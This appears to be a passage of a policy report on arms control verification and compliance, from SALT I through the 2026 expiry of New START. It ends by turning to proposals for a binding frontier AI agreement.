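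Coe and Vaynman, in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report little support in the conference transcripts or in internal British and American papers for the idea that governments singled out battleships as especially threatening. If governments had done so, Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons might offer another explanation. Delegates did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each government described the ones it relied on most as defensive.

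### From the missile freeze to SALT I

Both superpowers saw the trade-off early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA concluded that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons and easier for it to learn American secrets. A Soviet disarmament proposal of 1959 described the same difficulty and suggested expanding inspectors' access in stages as the two sides disarmed.

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' numbers of long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also had doubts about them, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past missile defences.

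SALT I succeeded eight years later without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit photographs from American satellites, which had become good enough for Washington to stop asking for access. The negotiators limited launchers because missile silos and submarines could be counted reliably by satellite, but missiles could not.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the change differently, attributing it more to how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles than to better American cameras. By 1962, American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but it could not clearly separate the space programme from the missile force because both used the same rockets and launch facilities. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began putting its missiles in underground silos, while its larger space rockets still took off from well-known sites above ground. In a 1971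 estimate, American intelligence distinguished the two easily.

The balance of forces had changed too. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, whereas SALT I let it keep more launchers than the United States. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the earlier Soviet disadvantage only in a footnote. Satellites improved, missiles became easier to recognise and the Soviet position strengthened within the same eight years, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which change mattered most.

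### How the INF negotiators narrowed inspections

Satellites could not check compliance in the same way for intermediate-range missiles, because these were smaller and travelled on launchers that crews could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, calling them a cover for spying.

American officials eventually realised they could not accept the proposal either. Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants, where they might learn about stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

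One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and looked similar from the outside. If inspectors opened every canister, they would learn the details of a missile that the Soviet Union could legally keep.

In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor a factory's exits. Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site, and American experts developed an X-ray sensor that could measure a missile's second stage through its canister. This let inspectors identify an SS-20 at the gate without learning much about an SS-25.

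The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one plant on each side. Inspectors could also check the initial stocks, watch missiles being destroyed, confirm that sites had closed and make some visits at short notice. Vaynman and Volpe add that the inspections were due to end after a set period, which limited how much each side could learn about the other's forces over time. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted a lower chance of detection to keep more of their own secrets.

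The sensor accounts for only part of the change. Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the dangers of inspection. In August 1986 Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, told the Politburo that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians overruled him. Inspections also helped Gorbachev see better what his own military was doing. By 1987 the Americans were proposing to keep inspectors at the gates of missile plants, while Soviet negotiators were offering to let them inside, though some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs.

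This makes the INF Treaty less straightforward evidence for the model. The severity of the trade-off depends on technology and on what leaders think a rival would do with the information. Gorbachev's government may have judged the risk to be small partly because it wanted an agreement. In 1988 minutes that Vaynman quotes, US Secretary of State George Shultz described the same kind of judgement, saying the administration would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against their impact on "our own security".

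### Iraq as the severe case

Iraq had stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself.

The United States could not check Iraq's compliance from outside. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had hidden how far its nuclear programme had advanced. It then concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Any convincing inspection had to include the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office organised his protection, so inspecting them risked exposing secrets about his personal security.

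Saddam Hussein had good reason to worry about inspections, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting new requests from inspectors would endanger the regime. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces and security sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

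Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam would have let inspectors go anywhere if their visits had not endangered him, and that the United States would then not have gone to war in 2003. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction support the first claim better than the second. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they visited presidential sites, but the United States invaded four months later. Permanent inspections might eventually have reassured the American government, but it may have wanted a new regime in Baghdad whatever the inspectors found.

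### Domestic politics and the test ban

Other scholars blame domestic politics for many failed negotiations, because opponents in the US Senate can demand more inspections than the other side will accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that American hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much harm it could do. If monitoring had not risked exposing secrets, both governments could have accepted as much of it as the most suspicious group wanted.

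That reply works only if the critics are sincere. Coe and Vaynman themselves note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In 1984 the Defense Secretary's office wanted the draft chemical weapons treaty to open all government and military facilities to inspectors. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept. American demands are therefore not always evidence of how much monitoring Washington needed, even if Moscow refused them because it feared spying.

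The negotiations over a full nuclear test ban illustrate both explanations. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

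The trade-off helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted few visits. Its negotiators said that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage, and an American government paper from 1963 concluded that the Soviet Union's main concern was military, since inspectors might help the United States choose targets. But the trade-off explains less about the gap between three visits and seven. Four more visits probably would not have greatly changed what American spies could learn or how confident the United States could be. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept.

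Soviet ideology is a less convincing explanation. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which exposed no military sites on Soviet territory. The United States could be just as protective of its secrets. In 1991 it opposed stronger monitoring of the Biological Weapons Convention, largely to shield its biodefence programme.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

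Checking compliance without exposing secrets is harder for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe argue that calling a technology "dual-use" does not explain why states can limit some weapons and not others. They look instead at two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

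Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Higher integration makes each inspection more dangerous to the country that allows it. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might learn about many other weapons, as well as commercial secrets that could help a foreign competitor.

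| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with no inspections or limited ones, as with warships and combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone" in which agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons and drones |

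Vaynman and Volpe test these predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They count 29 episodes because some technologies changed category over time. Five episodes are in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, and the later periods of biotechnology and space technology. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems.

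Space technology is the most useful case because a spacecraft's purpose became harder to identify while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s, American intelligence could identify the purpose of Soviet satellites fairly well, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not need its own verification system. By the late 1970s, satellites served many military and commercial purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the US Space Shuttle as such a weapon, and American officials struggled to find a way to prove it was not. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and inspections might reveal too much.

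These difficulties were real, but the administration had another reason to reject a ban. In 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. A government that does not want a limit can always say it is unverifiable, so official statements about verification are weaker evidence than they look.

Nuclear technology shows that inspections can sometimes work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to detect which it is doing. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet members of inspection teams would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since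 the Soviet Union would then have less reason to attack. Inspectors would learn a good deal about the country's nuclear industry but little about the rest of its defences.

Vaynman and Volpe's classification of cases fits the record reasonably well, but five episodes are too few to show that the dead zone is permanent. Long-range missiles moved out of the difficult category when the Soviet Union began to deploy them differently. A government that wanted a treaty could deliberately make such a change by keeping military systems separate from civilian ones.

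Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because the signs of its purpose may be deep inside the software and it will probably have uses almost everywhere. They suggest that governments focus on rules for behaviour instead of limits on capabilities. Violations of these rules would be easier to see, but only after they had done damage.

### Ways to reveal less

In theory, a third party could remove the trade-off by carrying out the inspections and reporting only whether a state was complying. But Coe and Vaynman point out that each side would have to trust the inspectors both to report violations and to keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the United Nations teams in Iraq gives a weaker country good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets.

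Negotiators can also limit something that outsiders can check safely. Inspectors can verify a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs if they have access to a few large plants that work slowly. Verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons might require inspections at many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this logic, providing for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman answer that Iran might have refused a deal that closed it, and that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

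Another approach is to give inspectors tools that collect very little. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes research on "information barriers", which remove sensitive details from measurements of nuclear warheads, and on methods of confirming that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. The monitoring state must be able to restrict what such a tool collects and prove to its rival that the restriction works, which the article calls demonstrable control. This is easier with a fixed camera than with a human inspector. A host country can decide where an inspector goes and confiscate their notes, but it cannot control which way they look or find out what they remember.

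To show that a sensor collects only the permitted data, its owner may have to reveal how it works, which may itself be secret. An older, familiar device may therefore be more acceptable than a better new one. Disputes can still arise, as they did after the INF Treaty took effect, when Soviet officials accused the Americans of using the X-ray sensor to take images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

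Better unilateral monitoring avoids these problems because it does not require the rival's permission. Small commercial satellites now photograph much of the world frequently and cheaply. Governments can publish commercial images as evidence of a violation, but are often reluctant to reveal what their spy satellites can detect. But a country that knows what satellites can detect may get better at hiding from them. In 1979, members of Congress questioned whether the United States could still verify SALT II after the Soviet Union appeared to have obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites.

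Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach if it also makes inspectors better spies. Drones are useful for observing a country from outside, but a government may hesitate to let a rival fly them around its bases, since they can collect so many kinds of information. AI could help analysts find violations faster. But the inspected country would not know what else an algorithm might infer from the data, and the country that owned the algorithm would probably want to keep it secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* therefore predicts that using AI in monitoring would make agreements less likely, even though it would make cheating easier to catch.

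## How far the Cold War agreements restrained the superpowers

To judge how much an agreement restrained the superpowers, we need to know what it limited, whether both sides complied, and what they would probably have built without it. Treaty texts, official data and monitoring can answer most of the first two questions. The third always involves guesswork, though governments' actions sometimes provide good evidence, such as when they scrap usable weapons to stay within a limit or add weapons as soon as a limit lapses.

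### The two SALT agreements

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine missile tubes. It allowed the United States up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950 on no more than 62 modern submarines. To reach these totals, each country had to retire an older launcher for every tube it added beyond an agreed starting number.

The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement limited missile launchers but not how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and Soviet versions followed in the mid-1970s. The American Minuteman III carried three, so 550 silos that had held one warhead each could now hold 1,650 in total. The Poseidon missile carried about ten, which put nearly 5,000 warheads in 496 submarine tubes. The Soviet Union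 eventually had ten-warhead missiles in 308 silos, for a total of 3,080 warheads. Both sides could therefore expand their arsenals without breaking the launcher limits. Over the 1970s the American strategic arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads to 10,000, and the Soviet one from roughly 2,000 to at least 6,000.

Both governments complied fairly well. In early 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and it finished dismantling them by June. The Soviet Union complained that American shelters over some silos were hiding them from satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Officials settled both matters in the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body for questions about compliance.

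The freeze on silos may have prevented very little, but the submarine limit had a more visible effect. As new Soviet submarines went to sea from 1978, the Soviet Union took older ones out of its missile force, about a dozen by the mid-1980s, although they probably had years of service left. It did this even though the Interim Agreement had formally expired in October 1977 and the limit was no longer legally binding.

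SALT II filled part of the gap that SALT I had left. Besides capping launchers and bombers, it barred both sides from putting more warheads on their existing types of missile. It limited the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, to ten warheads, though some American analysts thought it could carry 20 or more. If the Soviet Union had put 20 on each of its 308 SS-18s, it would have had 3,080 more warheads without building any new silos.

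The superpowers observed the unratified SALT II treaty well but not fully. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1979 and would have had to scrap some 250 of them to reach the final ceiling of 2,250, but it never did because the treaty never took effect. The Reagan administration also accused the Soviets of encrypting missile test data and of deploying a second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one. Soviet officials replied that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an old design.

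In 1985 President Reagan had a usable missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not push the United States over a SALT II limit. He abandoned the policy of staying within the limits in May 1986, and that November the United States exceeded one of them by adding another bomber equipped with cruise missiles. The Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being, perhaps because it still valued the restraint, or perhaps because it had no plans to exceed them.

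### The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

As amended in 1974, the ABM Treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at one site and prohibited it from defending its whole territory. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota, but in October 1975, the day after the site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it.

The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be built along a country's border and face outward. Large radars in the interior could help guide interceptors and would take years to build, so the rule was meant to give warning of a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking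 spacecraft.

The Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the radar site in 1987 and then stopped work on it. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union tore it down. *No Losers*, Perkovich's favourable account of arms control, counts this as a violation that the treaty process corrected. *Arms Control* (2021), a more sceptical brief by the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman for the Washington think tank CSBA, calls the correction of Soviet violations one prerequisite for the agreements that followed. The correction took six years, but the radar never operated, so the Soviet Union gained almost nothing from it.

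It is harder to say what the ABM Treaty prevented. Its supporters thought that if one side built missile defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Perkovich quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such a race would impose "colossal costs" on both countries without making either much safer.

Dodge argues that events disproved this theory. Soviet strategic warheads multiplied after the United States gave up a nationwide defence in 1972. When the United States left the treaty thirty years later, the two countries agreed to cut their offensive forces. The treaty did not stop the offensive build-up, as she says, but both sides had begun work on missiles with several warheads before they signed it, partly to attack each other's silos. The cuts after 2002 also came when Russia had much less money for weapons.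 Russia later responded to American defences with new kinds of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that President Putin has described a heavy missile, a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, among others, as ways around those defences.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably saved the United States and the Soviet Union the expense of competing in missile defence for some years, but it restrained offensive weapons much less than its supporters had hoped.

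### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention required little of the United States because President Nixon had ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and the military was already destroying its stocks.

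The Soviet Union had promised to give up biological weapons, but its programme grew to its greatest size while the Biological Weapons Convention was in force. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines but secretly developed weapons. By the late 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

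Outsiders got one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Proof of the wider programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

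The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the ABM Treaty, was the size of a large building, and satellites found it before it was finished. A biological weapons laboratory is harder to detect because it looks much like any other laboratory from above. Perkovich writes only that Russia "did not comply fully" with the Biological Weapons Convention, which greatly understates what happened.

Inspections might have exposed the programme, or at least made it smaller, but this is uncertain. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw much that alarmed them, but their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some areas. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a convention with inspections, and might then have built the same weapons without breaking a promise.

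### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty produced the clearest physical result of any Cold War agreement. By 1 June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched.

The treaty was still narrow. The missiles it covered accounted for less than a twentieth of the superpowers' nuclear weapons, and each country could keep the warheads. But the main missiles were new. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20 in 1976, and it destroyed all 654 of them. The American Pershing II had reached Europe only in late 1983. Governments do not usually scrap modern weapons a few years after paying for them, so without the treaty both countries probably would have kept most of these missiles for a long time.

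For about two decades there was only one notable compliance problem. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had quietly given some banned missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty was signed.

Russia came to see the treaty as a burden. Edelman recounts that in 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested about it to his American counterpart. Two years later Ivanov told the next defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Washington and Moscow tried to persuade other countries to accept the same ban, but none would. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop the 9M729, a missile that could fly at the prohibited ranges.

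The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, several years before Russia tested the missile. American intelligence still discovered the tests, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation. Russia denied it, made accusations of its own and deployed the missile. Discovering the violation did not stop it, perhaps because Russia did not much mind losing the treaty.

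### START I and New START

START I gave each side seven years to cut its strategic forces to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers under the treaty's counting rules. By that count, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. In December 2001 the United States had 5,949 and Russia had 5,518, so each had cut its total by about 45 per cent.

These were large reductions, and both governments could check them through inspections. The treaty probably deserves less credit for the Russian cuts than for the American ones, because Russia could not have afforded to replace its ageing Soviet missiles. By July 2009 Russia's total had fallen to 3,897, more than 2,000 below the ceiling. The American total had hardly moved, at 5,916. (This does not mean that the United States had 5,916 warheads on its missiles and bombers. START I assigned a fixed number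 of warheads to each type of missile, even if some of them carried fewer.)

New START came closer to counting real warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. The inspected side first had to declare how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the inspected side opened it. It could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could count them. Each side could also make up to eight inspections a year at places that held only non-deployed weapons.

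The treaty also limited each side to 800 launchers, including empty ones, so that neither could keep hundreds of spare silos and tubes ready for a quick build-up. But it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count.

New START required much more of one party than the other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the first official data, from the day the treaty took effect in February 2011:

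| | Treaty limit | United States, 2011 | Russia, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Measured against the forces of 2011, New START required fairly deep cuts from the United States and very shallow ones from Russia. The United States had to cut 250 warheads and 182 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia had to reduce only its total number of launchers, and could have added 13 warheads and 179 deployed missiles and bombers.

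Russia and the United States could nearly double their deployed nuclear arsenals if both added as many warheads as possible. *The Aftermath* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines. Both could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers.

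Nobody knows how much the superpowers would have restrained themselves without the agreements. In March 2023 the United States reported 1,419 deployed strategic warheads, 131 below the New START limit, according to data published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website. The warhead limit therefore probably did not hold down American numbers for much of the treaty's life.

Compliance with New START was good for most of the treaty's life. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the State Department found the United States and Russia in full compliance in 2020. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia stopped supplying data but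 promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

This left the limits in place with almost no cooperative monitoring. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) still concluded from American intelligence, with high confidence, that Russia had not gone far over any limit in 2024. The department also thought that Russia had been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. Inspections would not have removed all doubt, but they would have let Americans count the warheads on as many as ten missiles and made it riskier for Russia to declare a false number.

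Satellites and other monitoring that a country could do on its own could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. The department did not consider the possible excess a threat to American national security, which suggests that the lack of inspections mattered more for trust in the treaty than for immediate safety.

### Why the agreements ended

START I lasted its full fifteen years, and New START replaced it fourteen months later. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START ended in a less orderly way, each for more than one reason.

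Only the INF Treaty ended directly because of cheating. The United States withdrew in August 2019, saying it would not be the only party to comply. It had stayed in earlier treaties despite violations, including the ABM Treaty during the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Biological Weapons Convention after Yeltsin admitted Soviet violations. A violation seems to end a treaty when the other side also has its own reasons to leave. According to Edelman, one reason to leave the INF Treaty was that conventional missiles with the banned ranges could help the United States deter attacks. The Federation of American Scientists notes that sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

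New technology mattered most for the ABM Treaty. By the late 1990s American engineers were testing interceptors that could destroy a warhead by hitting it directly, and the missile defences that Pentagon officials had hoped for in 1972 seemed closer. In August 1998 North Korea tested a long-range missile. President Clinton tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence against countries like North Korea. When that failed, President George W. Bush withdrew in June 2002, although Russia was complying with the treaty. The United States has since deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed. But these interceptors, based in Alaska and California, defend the whole country, which the treaty prohibited regardless of their number.

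Countries outside the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START contributed to the end of all three. North Korea and Iran gave the United States a reason to want missile defences. China, Pakistan and Iran were building the kinds of missile that Russia had given up under the INF Treaty. China's growing arsenal became the main American objection to extending the limits of New START. Outside arsenals matter more as treaties reduce those of the superpowers. In the 1980s China had perhaps 200 nuclear weapons, about 2 per cent as many as each superpower had on its strategic forces. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, about two-thirds of what New START let the United States or Russia deploy.

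Domestic politics had more effect on when agreements ended than on whether they ended. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension of New START if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused. Within two weeks of taking office, President Biden extended the treaty for five years. Perkovich thinks that polarisation in the United States now makes it very hard to win support for any agreement that Russia or China would accept. He also thinks that Russia tends to cheat on treaties, while the United States tends to withdraw from them. He suggests that governments without opposition parties or free media may find secret violations less risky.

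None of these causes explains Russia's suspension of New START very well. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* (2023), Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia had no pressing military need to escape the limits and promised to keep them. It was using the treaty to pressure Washington over the war. Gray's prediction that hostility defeats arms control explains this much better than any fault in the treaty's terms does.

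### Limits since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea but never formally answered it. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes the explanation Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the day before the treaty expired, that real arms control was now impossible without China. When New START ended on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia had no legal limit on their strategic forces.

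Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said a future agreement should cover every Russian nuclear weapon, including the short-range ones in which Russia has a large lead, and deal with China's build-up (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, because the United States and Russia had to cut their much larger arsenals first.

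Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February 2026 that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. Both governments had observed SALT II in a similar way, but Reagan had publicly made the same promise as Moscow, and no American official did so in 2026. According to the Antiwar.com report *State Department Official* (2026), Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" on the limits.

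Within a week of New START's expiry, the US Navy was also putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). To meet the treaty's limits, the Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each boat, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them. The Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to add warheads to its Minuteman missiles and make all its B-52 bombers able to carry nuclear weapons again. Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds that 30 of the 76 bombers had been limited to conventional weapons. The Navy's move is some of the best evidence that New START restrained the United States, at least in the treaty's last years.

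Formal talks had still not begun by September 2026, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday", because a new treaty would take long and detailed work by experts (DeCamp 2026, in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). A few older agreements on preventing accidents and misunderstandings remained in force, but they did not limit weapons.

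On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three powers' leaders. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation. In their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits and no date for the dialogue to begin. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

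### Two readings of the same record

The table sets out how well each agreement held and what its history supports.

| Agreement | Compliance | How it ended | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Good, with some late dismantling | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it until 1986 | Rivals can keep a limit without a legal duty, but will build whatever it leaves out |
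| SALT II | Mostly good, with disputes over the SS-25 and test data | Never in force; the United States exceeded a limit in 1986 | Limits on warheads per missile can matter more than limits on launchers |
| ABM Treaty | One clear Soviet violation, later corrected | US withdrawal in 2002 | A limit can last for decades and still fail when one side wants the weapon |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very large secret Soviet violation | Still in force | A ban without verification may restrain only those who have already stopped |
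| INF Treaty | Good until about 2008 | US withdrawal in 2019, after Russian cheating | Rivals will sometimes destroy modern weapons |
| START I | Good | Expired in 2009 | Inspections can make very large cuts credible |
| New START | Good until 2022, then no inspections | Expired in 2026 | Limits can outlast trust for a few years, but not indefinitely |

Supporters of arms control emphasise how far the arsenals have fallen. According to Perkovich, the United States peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union at 40,000, while each side has had roughly 4,000 strategic warheads in recent years. He argues that restraint and better political relations reinforce each other, so it is a mistake to ask which came first. Supporters can also point out that every nuclear treaty violation listed in the table was small compared with what the treaty covered, and that American intelligence found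 each one.

Treaties account for only part of the fall in nuclear stockpiles. The American stockpile shrank from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,500 in 1987, before any treaty required deep cuts, as the military retired weapons it no longer needed. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons under parallel promises that neither side could verify. START I and New START limited each country's deployed weapons but left both free to keep others in storage.

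Sceptics such as Dodge think that authoritarian governments keep treaties only when it suits them. They can also argue that treaties sometimes helped new weapons get funding, because presidents often had to promise the military and the Senate new weapons in return for supporting a treaty. Perkovich, though not a sceptic, quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in early 1972 that officials were using the SALT talks to push Congress into spending more on arms.

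The sceptics' case is strongest on the Biological Weapons Convention. It is weakest on the INF Treaty, under which Moscow destroyed more missiles than Washington did, and on START I, under which Moscow cut its forces by a similar proportion. It also overlooks the submarines that the Soviet Union took out of service in the late 1970s and 1980s, which Moscow would have kept if it had observed limits only when they required no sacrifice.

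The agreements did restrain the superpowers, but only narrowly. They worked best on large weapons that the other side could count, and both superpowers put their effort into whatever a treaty left out. Inspections probably help make governments comply, but a government that already means to cheat has good reason to prefer a treaty without them. The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention may therefore reflect Soviet intentions in 1972 as well as the treaty's lack of inspections.

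## Positions on a binding frontier AI agreement, and what governments have agreed

Private companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments owned the weapons they negotiated about during the Cold War. Some of the strongest calls to restrain frontier AI have come from its developers. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says this would be "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

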